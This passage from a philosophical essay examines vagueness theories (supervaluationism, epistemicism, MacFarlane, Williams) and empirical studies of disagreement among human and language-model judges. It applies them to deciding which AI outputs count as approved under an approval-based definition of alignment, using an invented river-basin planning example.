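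MacFarlane represents a conversation by the combinations of facts and complete policies that the speakers haven't ruled out. Everyone accepts a statement if it holds in all of them. This resembles supervaluationism, but it concerns acceptance rather than truth, so some of the oddities disappear. People often accept that Smith or Jones committed a murder without accepting that it was Smith or that it was Jones. In the same way, an authority could accept that A or B is approved while leaving open which. Supervaluationists discourage asserting borderline statements because such statements aren't true. MacFarlane treats such an assertion as a proposal, which the others may accept or reject.

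On this view, an official who says "the improved commissioner would approve plan A" may be proposing to count E1 and E2 as improved and exclude E3, rather than guessing at a hidden fact. But the authority adopted its definition as a check on its own plans, and the check weakens if officials can resolve every split by proposing the evaluators who suit them. Much depends on who must accept the proposal. If the farmers must, it may fail.

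If the worker calls one apple large, he has to call every bigger apple large too, but counting evaluator E1 as improved implies nothing about whether E3 counts as improved.

MacFarlane thinks people usually resist sharp lines because they want to stay flexible. A college admissions office, for example, would be unwise to fix a minimum score before reading the applications. A sharp line can make sense if every case must be classified and the useful criteria are clear from the start. The river authority has to decide what to do with each plan, but it may not yet know which criteria will be useful.

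### Almost nothing is strictly true

Braun and Sider (2007), in *Vague, So Untrue*, hold that a sentence needs a single exact meaning to be true or false, and that vague sentences don't have one. On their view, even "a million piled stones are a heap" is not true, and neither is "if five piled stones are a heap, then five piled stones are a heap". They accept that this applies to their own paper.

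Braun and Sider call a sentence approximately true if it is true on every legitimate way of making it exact, and they think people harmlessly ignore vagueness when they say such sentences. "Plan C is approved" is approximately true, while "plan A is approved" is neither approximately true nor approximately false. "A or B is approved" is also approximately true, but they would still advise against saying it, because it prompts the question "which?" The speaker can't answer, and then people can no longer ignore the vagueness.

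MacFarlane objects that truth on every reading doesn't make an assertion acceptable. Suppose someone says that Bonny went to the bank, but means neither a riverbank nor a place that keeps money. MacFarlane thinks the speaker has failed to assert anything, even if Bonny visited both.

The theory mostly changes how the authority should word its rules. If the authority released only plans that are strictly and truly aligned, it would release nothing. If it released plans that are approximately aligned, meaning aligned on every legitimate reading, it would release C and withhold A, as a supervaluationist would.

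### Could an observation settle it?

Further inquiry can often resolve ordinary ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions murder investigations that stalled because the suspect had an identical twin. Some became solvable when detectives learned that identical twins have different fingerprints. People can also give up on a question too early. Many physicists stopped asking whether heat is the absence of cold or cold the absence of heat after Ernst Mach ridiculed the question as indeterminate.

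The authority can therefore test a split before treating it as a gap. It could give E3 the data that only E1 has, and give E1 more time to reflect. If they then agree about plan A, the disagreement probably came from something that one of them lacked. If they still disagree, the authority has some reason to stop running simulations of this kind.

A lasting disagreement wouldn't refute epistemicism, because no amount of inquiry can remove the ignorance that Williamson describes. We would also expect lasting disagreement if there is a gap, or if the plans are on a par and the evaluators have committed to different ones. Correcting a misprint in plan A wouldn't show which explanation is right either, because someone who is merely unsure which plan is better may stay unsure after a small improvement.

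In *Vagueness Without Ignorance*, Dorr (2003) asks whether a glass that is two-thirds full is "pretty full". People don't want to say yes or no, and it is natural to think that someone who knew all the relevant facts wouldn't want to either. People also hesitate to say whether there is intelligent life elsewhere in the galaxy, but only because they lack information. This suggests imagining a commissioner who knows everything and asking whether she would still hesitate. But an epistemicist can agree with the other side about everything she would say and do, and would still say that if she hesitates, she doesn't know everything, because she doesn't know where the boundary is.

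Betting doesn't clearly distinguish the theories either. Suppose that, for each of the 100 steps in the compensation series, someone bets that approval doesn't stop there. The encyclopedia describes an epistemicist argument that they must lose one bet, so the bookmaker can demand payment without knowing which one. A supervaluationist has to agree, since each evaluator stops approving at exactly one step.

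The theories differ over what the authority should think about its own decision. An epistemicist can assign each evaluator a probability of being the right one and regard releasing plan A as a gamble. Someone who believes in a gap can't, because on that view no evaluator is the right one, and so needs another rule for deciding whether to release the plan.

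## How often do evaluators split on real AI outputs?

E1, E2 and E3 are invented, and nobody can interview an idealized evaluator, so the available evidence comes from human raters and from language models that developers use as judges. These real judges get tired, misread things and lack information, so when two of them disagree, one may have made a mistake that an idealized evaluator would not make. Counting their disagreements can therefore overstate indeterminacy. It can also understate it, because raters with the same blind spot may agree about an output that better-informed versions of them would dispute. The count is more informative if we also know why the raters disagreed, or whether they would disagree again.

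### Three judges and one rulebook

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, looked for situations that documents of this kind fail to settle. They started from a list of 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models express in conversation, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had language models write user requests that set the two values against each other. In one request, a user who is about to meet the board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to the cloud will halve IT costs. To make the choices harder, the researchers added versions in which the user already favours one side. This gave them over 300,000 varied scenarios.

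Twelve models answered the requests. One of them, Claude 4 Opus, described a range of possible answers to each request, from 0 (strongly opposing a value) to 6 (strongly favouring it), and an automated process scored the models' answers on that scale. At least two models differed significantly in over 220,000 scenarios, and in more than 70,000 most of the models diverged widely. These figures measure differences between models' answers, not splits between evaluators. Two very different answers can both be acceptable, just as E2 approves both A and C. When a user asked how to build self-defence tools, for example, all the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a firearm from household items. Some suggested other ways to stay safe and others only refused, but all the answers passed the compliance check.

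That check is the part of the study that bears on approval. Three judges (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) each received the whole Model Spec, a scenario and a response from one of five OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, o3 and o4-mini). They labelled the response compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. This means o3 judged some of its own answers. All of these models date from 2024 or 2025, and the rates may differ for their successors.

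Across 5,000 responses, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% as non-compliant or ambiguous, o3 flagged 35.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5%. Claude agreed with o3 on 67.5% of responses and with Gemini on 72.4%, while o3 and Gemini agreed on 76.8%.

Agreement of about 70% is less impressive than it sounds, because judges who labelled at random would often agree too. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this. If P is the average agreement between pairs of judges and C is the agreement we would expect by chance, then

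κ = (P − C) / (1 − C)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here the observed agreement, P, is 0.722. The judges flagged 40% of responses on average and passed 60%, so the agreement expected by chance, C, is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. Kappa is (P − C)/(1 − C) = 0.202/0.48, or 0.42, as Zhang and colleagues report. Statisticians usually call this moderate agreement.

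We can also work out how often the three judges were not unanimous. In a two-to-one vote, two of the three pairs disagree. Since 27.8% of all pairs disagreed, the judges must have split on 1.5 times as many responses, or about 42%. (It is a coincidence that this matches kappa.)

Some of these splits closely resemble disputes over a vague word. A parent with only a high-school diploma asked for a home science curriculum that leaves out evolution and climate change, and a model wrote one. The judge o3 passed it because it contained no scientific falsehoods. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged it on the grounds that leaving out two well-established theories conflicts with the Model Spec's emphasis on factual accuracy. Both judges had read the same rule, but only Claude applied "factual" to what a text omits as well as to what it asserts. In another case, a model explained how banks assess loans. Claude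 passed the explanation as educational, while o3 flagged it for not saying that the model isn't a licensed financial adviser.

Zhang and colleagues checked such cases and concluded that most disagreements came from different interpretations rather than oversights. They add that no judge was strict or lenient in every context, although Claude flagged about a third more responses than either of the others. Sometimes a single judge reached no verdict, which is closer to abstaining than to disagreeing with the other judges. Claude called some responses ambiguous because it couldn't tell whether a disclaimer made the answer to a sensitive request safe enough.

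### When one objection is enough

The researchers then asked how often all five OpenAI models failed on the same request. They took 1,000 scenarios at random from the whole collection, 1,000 from those where the twelve models disagreed widely, and 1,000 from those where the OpenAI models disagreed widely. The judges decided by majority vote whether to flag each response.

| Scenarios | All five responses pass | At least one flagged | All five flagged |
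|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| Wide disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| Wide disagreement among OpenAI's models | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

When they sorted scenarios more finely by how far the OpenAI models diverged, the share with all five responses flagged rose from 0.7% at the low end to 9.7% at the high end. The high-end share was 49.4% if one judge's objection was enough to flag a response.

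The higher figure shows the effect of requiring unanimity. If any judge can flag a response, it passes only when all three call it compliant. This is the supervaluationist test for determinate approval, with these judges as the admissible evaluators. A developer who applied it could release none of the five responses in about half of the hardest scenarios, compared with about a tenth under majority rule. In the 39.7% of scenarios where the two rules differ, at least one response had majority support, but every response had at least one objector. Majority rule would let the developer release a response in those cases, but contradictions can arise when judges also vote on their reasons.

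The 49.4% may include scenarios in which some or all responses are indeterminate rather than determinately disapproved. A response is indeterminate if two judges pass it and one flags it, and different judges may have objected to different responses. An "ambiguous" label also counts as an objection here, so some flags record uncertainty rather than rejection.

Some failures involve no split between evaluators. The Model Spec tells models to "assume best intentions", but it also restricts dangerous information. If a request might come from a legitimate researcher or from someone planning harm, answering may break the restriction and refusing may break the instruction to assume best intentions. Three judges could agree that every available response breaks a rule, as E1, E2 and E3 agree in rejecting plan D. The standard then contradicts itself, even if all three judges read it the same way.

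We can't infer from the study how often splits occur in ordinary use, because its scenarios force a conflict and the last figures come from the scenarios that divided the models most. Zhang and colleagues also note in a summary of their paper that they took the values from conversations with Claude and mostly used Claude models to measure disagreement. They accept that differences in training may explain some of the divergence between models.

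### Judges who disagree with themselves

A judge may also change its verdict when it sees the same output again. The 2025 paper *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* describes a test in which 12 judge models scored responses to 5,000 prompts, ten times each. The scores fluctuated even though only the random seed changed. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested 11 model judges and found that irrelevant features such as apologetic phrasing could distort their verdicts about which source of text was safer.

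People are inconsistent too. *Consistency is Key* (2025) reports that annotators gave inconsistent answers around 25% of the time across four language tasks.

Inconsistency of that size can produce many splits by itself. Suppose a rater answers the same yes-or-no questions twice and changes her answer to 25% of them. Two raters with exactly her standards and her inconsistency would disagree on 25% of the questions, and three such raters would fail to be unanimous on 37.5%. Pairs of judges in Zhang and colleagues' study disagreed on about 28% of responses. That rate is compatible with their splits being mostly noise, but we can't infer that they were, because the tasks were different and the judges were models.

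The judges' written reasons are better evidence because they show two readings of one rule. Still, a judge run again with another seed might have argued for the opposite reading. Repeating each judgement would test this, but *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports that studies often don't measure whether human or model judges agree with themselves.

### What a forced choice hides

Most rating tasks make the rater pick one answer. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) examine the effect of this when more than one answer is reasonable, a condition they call rating indeterminacy. Instead of picking one answer, raters can give a response set, which contains every rating they consider reasonable.

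Suppose 100 reviewers each assess two plans, X and Z.

| Plan | Only "approve" is reasonable | Only "reject" is reasonable | Both are reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Z | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The reviewers are split on plan X, but on plan Z they all agree that either verdict would do, which is closer to silence. If they have to choose and those who accept both verdicts pick one at random, both plans get about 50 approvals and 50 rejections, so the counts no longer distinguish them. If they instead reject when in doubt, plan Z gets 100 rejections and looks determinately disapproved, although no reviewer thought rejection was the only reasonable verdict.

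An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, separates three sources of variation in ratings.

1. Each rater has a stable response set, made up of the options she would consistently endorse if she rated carefully. Raters differ here because they interpret the task differently.
2. Lapses of attention may make her report a different set.
3. A forced choice makes her pick one option from the set she has reported.

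Let θ list the shares of raters who have each stable response set. A matrix E gives the probability of reporting each set given the stable one, and a matrix F gives the probability of choosing each option from a reported set. The distribution of forced choices, O, is then

O = F(Eθ)

Under θ, everybody is in the set "both" for plan Z. If there are no lapses, F alone determines whether O is 50–50 or unanimous rejection. Nobody can therefore recover θ from O without knowing how people choose when they accept both options. The model also makes the simplifying assumption that E and F are the same for all raters.

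The stable response set is a modest idealization. It corrects for a rater's carelessness without assuming that she has new information or reflects longer than the task requires. Researchers can still try to estimate it from real people's responses.

Forced choice can also lead a developer to pick the wrong model as a judge. Developers usually combine several human ratings into one "gold" label for each output and prefer the judge that matches these labels most often. Suppose people rate 100 outputs as toxic or not. Only one rating is reasonable for 60 of them. Both are reasonable for the other 40, which people call toxic when they have to choose. A careful judge gets all 60 clear cases right but calls the other 40 not toxic. A careless judge gets 20 of the clear cases wrong but calls the other 40 toxic. The careless judge matches 80 gold labels and the careful judge only 60, so the developer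 picks the careless one.

| | Matches the forced choices | Gives a reasonable rating |
|---|---|---|
| Careful judge | 60 | 100 |
| Careless judge | 80 | 80 |

A developer who relied on the forced choices would select the careless judge, which scores higher only because it, like people, tends to answer "toxic" when either answer is acceptable.

Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models on 11 real rating tasks. In the worst case, judges selected by the standard method performed 31% worse than those selected using response sets. An earlier version of the paper reported 34%, based on five models and one toxicity dataset.

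On a yes-or-no question, a "maybe" option can record the same information as a response set if raters are told to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. The "ambiguous" label in Zhang and colleagues' study gave judges a similar option, but merging it with "non-compliant" in the counts loses some of that information.

### Physicians and psychiatrists

Even experts disagree about AI outputs. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether AI answers to health questions met specific criteria. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of the 29,511 cases, each of which paired one answer with one criterion. Most cases had only two raters.

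Few of these physicians were generally strict or lenient. Physician identity explained 2.4% of the variance in the judgements, and removing the votes of seven unusual physicians lowered the rate of disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points. The criterion explained 15.8% of the variance. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the remaining 81.8% to physicians reacting differently to particular cases and to chance variation in each physician's judgements. But their model has no term for the individual case, so this remainder must also include real differences in quality between the answers.

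No physician rated the same case twice, so we can't use the data to separate lasting disagreement from momentary inconsistency. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of breast biopsies to show how large the inconsistency might be. When pathologists reread slides of atypia, a borderline category, they repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. Another study found 48% agreement between pathologists on such cases. The two studies measured agreement differently, but pathologists seem to disagree with themselves on borderline slides almost as often as they disagree with each other.

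Psychiatrists disagreed much more consistently in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026). Three psychiatrists rated 360 answers to invented mental-health messages, without knowing which of four models had written each answer. They used eight five-point scales, including one for empathy and one for how clearly the answer acknowledged the limits of an AI. Differences between the answers accounted for only about 27% of the variation in the ratings. The rest came from the raters and measurement error.

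The largest gap was on the scale for acknowledging limits, where expert C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers (92%), while expert A's ratings ranged from 3 to 5. Jafari and colleagues stress that C gave a 2 to 96% of the answers that A rated 4, but that adds little, given the 92% overall. C must have been applying a different standard, because lapses of attention wouldn't produce the same rating 332 times.

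Interviews revealed that C gave high marks only to answers that explicitly reminded the user that an AI, not a professional, had written them. For A, it was enough that the answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. These are two ways of making "appropriate boundaries" precise, and Jafari and colleagues regard both as defensible in psychiatric practice. If A gives an answer 4 and C gives it 2, the average of 3 corresponds to neither standard.

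The study had only three experts, too few to show how common each standard is among psychiatrists. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) also attributes much of the disagreement in its case study to stable differences between annotators, including pairs who regularly agreed or regularly diverged. But such general differences were small in HealthBench, possibly because evaluators judged one criterion at a time and had only two answers to choose from, which gave their general outlook less chance to affect their answers.

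### Do raters converge?

An approval-based definition idealizes the judge by improving their information, reasoning or reflection. If real raters agree more after such improvements, idealization would probably remove some of their splits.

In HealthBench, raters seem to disagree less when questions are clear and give enough context. Physicians had separately agreed on labels for some of the health questions, based on the kind of uncertainty involved. Raters disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the question was missing context or had ambiguous phrasing, compared with 13.2% where there was no uncertainty and 13.4% where medicine had no settled answer. Physicians may still agree on how to answer an open medical question, for instance by explaining that the evidence is mixed, and so agree on whether to approve a response.

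If supplying all the missing context brought the 28.0% down to the level of the others, disagreement across this part of the data would fall from about 19% to 13%, so most of it would remain. This estimate also compares different questions, because nobody added the missing context and asked the same physicians again.

More detailed definitions may also reduce disagreement. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) compares three human annotators with three models that had read a detailed definition of each category. On conversations about non-violent crime, the people split in 301 of every 1,000 cases and the models in 84. For harassment, the figures were much closer, at 43 and 38. Part of the difference may come from using models instead of people, and models can agree because they make the same mistakes, as the panel of nine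 language models did.

The effect of discussion is harder to measure. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), two annotators separately answered three questions about each of 120 recordings of AI agents at work. They agreed only 65.0% of the time on one question, so they met to clarify the criteria and then separately labelled all the recordings again. Agreement rose to 74.2%, but kappa fell slightly, from 0.317 to 0.306.

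The discrepancy comes from how kappa corrects for chance agreement. The reported figures imply that chance agreement rose from about 49% to 63%, as happens when annotators use one label much more often than the others. The extra agreement was therefore no more than expected from the new mix of labels. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, rose from 0.315 to 0.595. *Counting on Consensus*, a 2026 guide to these statistics, recommends reporting how widely the labels are spread alongside an agreement coefficient. It also warns against assuming that low agreement means bad data.

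The two annotators still disagreed on 80 of their 360 labels. They met again to review the evidence and resolved all 80, although the rules allowed them to leave a case open. This suggests that many splits disappear when people examine a case together. But the meeting was meant to produce one reference label for each question, and one annotator may sometimes have given way. E1, E2 and E3 each deliberate alone, so it is less clear that they would converge.

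Language models also agree more after they discuss a case. In *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (2026), a panel of models graded students' oral exams, deliberated, and graded them again. Perfect agreement rose from 29% to 74% of assessments in one group of students and from 49% to 86% in another. Each model's bias shrank but did not vanish, so a model that had given higher grades than the others tended to keep doing so.

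Before they began, the psychiatrists spent 90 minutes going through the scales, rating practice examples and discussing their differences. Nobody measured their agreement beforehand, so we can't tell whether this helped, but they still disagreed widely afterwards. C wanted an explicit reminder because an AI can't know how isolated its user is or whom the user might consult. A could accept this and still think a suggestion to see a professional is enough. Jafari and colleagues concede that longer training might have made the ratings look more consistent, but they doubt it would have removed the difference in outlook. They didn't test this, and 90 minutes is very little compared with the reflection described in approval-based definitions.

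## What should a system do when an output's status is indeterminate?

Supervaluations and partial predicates sort outputs into three groups, and degrees of approval allow many more, but the river authority either releases a plan or doesn't. So far plan C has made the decision easy, because all three evaluators approve it. Suppose the AI never finds plan C, so the authority can release A, B or D, or withhold every plan (N). All three evaluators reject D. E1 and E2 approve A, E3 approves B, and E2 also approves N.

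If the authority may do only what every evaluator approves, none of its options is permitted. It may not release A or B, but it also may not withhold both, because E1 and E3 reject leaving the basin without a plan.

Withholding is itself an output, but people tend to think of it as the absence of one, which makes this deadlock easy to miss. A system that withholds when in doubt chooses N, which one evaluator approves, over plan A, which two approve. The evaluators' approval doesn't justify this default, though there may be other good reasons for it, and legal systems have similar defaults.

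Each evaluator approves at least one available option, so no evaluator faces a deadlock on her own. The authority does, because no option has everyone's approval, as in the earlier list of plans A and B.

### Six rules for the same case

Some rules that might break the deadlock need more information than a list of approvals. Suppose the evaluators also rate each option from 0 to 1, and approve whatever they rate at 0.5 or more.

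| Option | E1 | E2 | E3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Plan B | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| N: withhold every plan | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.33 |

Six rules then give these results. The pairings in the third column apply the logics of vagueness as release rules, though nobody developed them for that purpose.

| Rule | What it allows | Treatment it fits | What the authority must add |
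|---|---|---|---|
| Release only what all approve | nothing | supervaluationism with gaps | a reason to forbid whatever is indeterminate |
| Release what anyone approves | A, B or N | subvaluationism | a reason to override the other evaluators |
| Choose the highest degree of approval | A | weighted evaluators, or epistemicism | weights or probabilities |
| Minimize the worst complaint | B | strengths of approval, kept separate for each evaluator | a shared rating scale |
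| Draw lots | A or B, by chance | supervaluationism without a hidden right evaluator | the odds |
| Refer the choice to a person | whatever the person chooses | partial predicates, or MacFarlane's proposals | someone entitled to decide |

A defender of the unanimity rule might appeal to caution. Williams (2017), in *Indeterminate Oughts*, mentions the idea that if it is wrong to bring something about, it is also wrong to risk bringing it about. He notes that one might extend this to indeterminacy, so that an act is wrong unless it determinately avoids the bad result. In the river basin example, this principle rules out A and B, but it also rules out N, since caution supports withholding only if withholding is itself clearly safe.

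The lenient rule has two versions that are easy to confuse. The authority could release any output that at least one evaluator approves, or any output that at least one evaluator does not reject. The two versions allow the same outputs when each evaluator gives a verdict on everything. But if there is a single commissioner and she neither approves nor rejects A, B or N, the first version allows none of them and the second allows all three.

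A system that chooses the plan with the highest degree will choose plan A as long as E3 has less than half the total weight. An epistemicist who considers each evaluator equally likely to be the right one will also choose A.

We can measure an evaluator's complaint about an option by how far she rates it below her favourite among those available. E3's complaint about plan A is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The largest complaint about B is E1's, at 0.7, and the largest about N is also E1's, at 0.8. Minimizing the worst complaint therefore selects B, which two of the three evaluators reject. This result depends on small differences in how the three evaluators use the scale. If E3 had rated A at 0.3 instead of 0.1, she would still have rejected it, but her complaint would have fallen to 0.6 and the rule would have selected A.

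This rule can also select something that everyone rejects. Suppose each evaluator rates plan K, a compromise, at 0.45. The worst complaint about K is 0.45, lower than for any other option, so the authority would release K even though it is determinately disapproved. The authority could prevent this by first removing every option that no evaluator approves.

Referring the choice to a person fits Soames's account of partial predicates, on which speakers may extend a word to a case that its rules leave open. The commissioner could decide that plan A counts as approved, and the authority would then have a legitimate decision. But idealized commissioners were consulted because the real one makes errors, and her decision doesn't show what they would all have approved. Plan A's status under the original definition would therefore stay the same.

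### Admissible options and maximal options

Economists and philosophers have studied similar deadlocks in people with incomplete preferences, who for some pairs of options neither prefer one nor regard the two as equally good. Levi argued in *Hard Choices* (1986) that people often have to act before they have balanced their conflicting values, and that a rational act then needs only to be admissible, not optimal. His criterion applies to options that the decision maker recognizes as available, so a plan C that the AI hasn't found doesn't affect which plans are admissible.

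*Conditional Choice with a Vacuous Second Tier* defines E-admissibility for someone who has a set of permissible probability functions and a set of permissible utility functions (numerical measures of how good each outcome is). An option is E-admissible if it has the highest expected utility on at least one pair of functions, one from each set. In the river basin case, the evaluators' ratings can serve as the utility functions, and the probabilities don't matter because everyone knows what each plan does. A plan is then E-admissible if at least one evaluator rates it highest.

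A weaker standard is maximality, which the forum post *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?* tentatively traces to the economist Amartya Sen in 1970. An option is maximal if no other available option is better according to every member of the set. The two standards differ from each other, and both differ from approval:

| Option | Somebody approves it | Admissible | Maximal |
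|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | yes | yes | yes |
| Plan B | yes | yes | yes |
| N: withhold every plan | yes | no | yes |
| Plan K | no | no | yes |

E2 approves N but prefers plan A, so N isn't admissible. N is still maximal, because E3 prefers it to A and E2 prefers it to B. Plan K is also maximal, even though everyone rejects it, so maximality is too weak a test for an authority that has adopted an approval-based definition.

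Admissibility can be too strong a requirement. Suppose the AI finds plan C after all and every evaluator rates it at 0.6. C is then determinately approved, but E1 and E2 prefer A and E3 prefers B, so no evaluator ranks C first and it isn't admissible. Levi's theory might still allow it, because he requires a set of probability functions to include all weighted averages of its members. If the authority treated ratings the same way, it would have to include an evaluator halfway between E1 and E3, who rates A at 0.5, B at 0.55 and C at 0.6, and so prefers C.

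But the authority doesn't need to invent a halfway commissioner to justify plan C, because its definition requires only approval. It can't adopt the rules of rational choice theories unchanged, since those rules are for finding the best option, and any option that is good enough satisfies an approval-based definition.

### Leaving permissibility indeterminate

*A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities* (Rinard 2015) applies supervaluations to the claims of decision theory. Some philosophers represent a person's beliefs by a set of probability functions instead of one, because the evidence may be too thin to support an exact probability. On Rinard's account, an action is determinately permissible if it is permissible according to every function in the set, and determinately impermissible if it is permissible according to none. Otherwise, it is indeterminate whether the action is permissible.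 She argues that other theorists overlooked this answer because they assumed that a decision theory must classify every action as permissible or impermissible.

If an act is permissible for an evaluator only when it is her favourite, Rinard's approach rules out N and K and leaves the permissibility of A and B indeterminate. If approval is enough for permissibility, the approach also leaves N indeterminate. Either way, the authority has fewer options but no guidance on which to pick. Rinard can fairly reply that if nothing makes one choice correct, a theory that named one would be mistaken. But somebody still has to decide, and the gap in the definition of alignment now leaves that decision unsettled too.

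It can still be clear what to do when an output's status is indeterminate. Williams's *Indeterminate Oughts* distinguishes indeterminacy in a morally relevant fact from indeterminacy in what a person ought to do. Suppose someone drunkenly told Mary he would vote for her, and this is a borderline case of promising. If a moral code included a rule that borderline promises never bind, he would know what to do even though it remained unclear whether he had promised. Similarly, the authority could have an exact rule for releasing plans of indeterminate status. The plans' status would still be indeterminate, and the authority would have to defend the rule separately.

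### Acting on one evaluator's view

Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, develops a theory of what to do when there is no fact to discover. He borrows a story from Peter van Inwagen in which a man called Alpha enters a machine, a man called Omega comes out, and it is indeterminate whether they are the same person. Beforehand, a broker offers Alpha a deal. If Alpha pays a small sum now, Omega will receive thousands of dollars. Alpha cares only about himself, and the outcomes have these values for him:

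| | If Alpha is Omega | If Alpha is not Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | 100 | −100 |
| Refuse | 10 | −90 |

Alpha isn't ignorant of anything, so he has no probabilities with which to average the outcomes. If the machine instead had a 50% chance of killing him, investing would have an expected value of 0 and refusing −40, so he should invest.

Williams imagines the offer repeated many times. If Alpha always refuses, whatever the prize, he treats Omega as somebody else, and if he always invests, he treats Omega as himself, so either policy settles a question that is supposed to be open. Alpha might also invest only when the prize is large enough, but Williams argues that this makes sense only if the case is one of ordinary uncertainty or Alpha believes in degrees of truth. Someone who rejects both views is left with inconstancy, investing on some occasions and refusing on others.

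Williams supports inconstancy with two rules. The first, Caprice, permits any act that is best on at least one precisification. He takes the name from Weatherson's manuscript *Decision making with imprecise probabilities*. The second, which he calls Randomize, has the person pick one of those acts at random, each with a probability equal to the share of precisifications on which it is best. In the river basin, the authority would choose plan A with a probability of 2/3 and plan B with a probability of 1/3. It would never choose N, because N is not best on any precisification.

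Williams's theory does not allow compromise. He describes a patient who is borderline between life and death. An expensive treatment is best if the patient is alive, and no treatment is best if he is dead. Doctors who were merely unsure whether he was alive might reasonably hedge with a cheap, mediocre treatment. If it is indeterminate whether he is alive, Williams forbids the cheap treatment, because it is best on neither precisification. For the same reason, his theory would forbid plan C if everyone rated it at 0.6, although C is the only plan that all three evaluators approve. An authority that borrows from Williams should therefore use his rules only when no determinately approved output is available.

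Williams also doesn't claim that inconstancy suits every kind of indeterminacy. In earlier work on "normative silence", he argued that calling a question indeterminate doesn't by itself settle what attitude people should take to it. If he is right, learning that plan A is indeterminate doesn't commit the authority to drawing lots. But *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values* argues that choices between conflicting values are choices under indeterminacy, which would bring the conflict between irrigation and fair compensation within the scope of his theory.

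### Coins and contractors

People usually draw lots with a coin or some other device, and Williams rejects that too. He treats choosing at random as a way of making up one's mind, but flipping a coin as a further option with its own value. E1 would rate a fair coin toss between A and B at 0.55, the average of 0.9 and 0.2. E2 would rate it at 0.6 and E3 at 0.5. Each evaluator rates her favourite plan higher than the toss, so on Williams's theory the toss is determinately impermissible.

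An approval-based definition gives the opposite result. All three ratings reach 0.5, so every evaluator approves the toss, which makes it determinately approved. But at least one evaluator will reject whichever plan wins, so the outcome is never determinately approved. This assumes that the evaluators rate a gamble at the average of its outcomes and judge it before the coin lands. Christiano allows his imagined overseer hindsight, and an evaluator with hindsight would know which plan had won and would rate that plan. An authority that wants to use lotteries therefore has to specify when its evaluators judge them.

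Hare's *Take the sugar* (2010) raises a related puzzle about options whose contents are unknown to the chooser. Suppose two contractors will each deliver a plan, one A and the other B. A coin toss has already determined who will deliver which, but the authority doesn't know the result. The contractors are alike except that one charges slightly less. Choosing the cheaper contractor looks obviously right, since the authority has the same chance of getting each plan from either contractor and saves some money.

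But if the authority could see the plans, it would be free to choose the more expensive contractor however the coin landed. E3 would think plan B worth the extra cost if the cheaper contractor had plan A, and E1 and E2 would think plan A worth it if the cheaper contractor had plan B. One might infer that the uninformed authority is also free to choose the more expensive contractor.

Hare's title gives his answer, and the evaluators support it. Before the plans are known, each evaluator rates the two contractors' plans equally on average, so all three prefer the lower price. The tempting inference fails because the permission to pay more comes from E3 in one case and from E1 and E2 in the other. *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017) reaches a similar conclusion on general grounds, arguing that people should compare such gambles by their chances of good outcomes even when they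 can't compare all the outcomes. The puzzle is harder for a single commissioner who has no ranking of A and B, because there are no complete rankings to consult. *Hard Choices Made Harder* starts from Hare's puzzle and shows that no decision theory for people with such gaps in their preferences can satisfy all of a handful of plausible constraints.

### Trading down by small steps

An authority that acts whenever at least one evaluator approves can also go wrong over several decisions, even if each is defensible. Plan A− is plan A without one useful pumping station. E1 and E2 rank A first, A− second and B third. E3 ranks B first, A second and A− third. The authority starts with plan A.

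1. Someone offers to replace A with B. E3 endorses the change, so the authority accepts.
2. Someone offers to replace B with A−. E1 and E2 endorse the change, so the authority accepts again.

The authority now has A−, and all three evaluators prefer A. It could then swap A− for B, and B for a version of A with two fewer pumping stations, losing another station in every round.

Fixed weights prevent this, because each swap would have to raise the plan's average rating, and A− can't have a higher average than A. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, uses a similar sequence to argue that perfectly rational people always have exact probabilities. The parallel conclusion here would be that the authority must settle on one evaluator or one exact set of weights, which is more than it needs to do to avoid losses.

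One reply is that the authority can plan ahead. Before accepting the first swap, it considers that the sequence could end with A, B or A−. Everyone prefers A to A−, so the authority rules out any course that ends with A−. It may keep A, or take B and resolve to keep it. The forum post *why not subagents* similarly holds that an agent with incomplete preferences must look beyond its immediate choice to avoid such losses. Bradley, in *Pick the sugar*, uses a puzzle about a diving holiday and a safari to argue that a person can have incomplete preferences and still choose rationally over time.

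Planning ahead works only if the authority knows that a second offer may come. If the offer to replace B with A− is a surprise, an authority that considers only its present options sees that two out of three evaluators favour the swap. Williams points out that no finite agent can plan for every possible offer.

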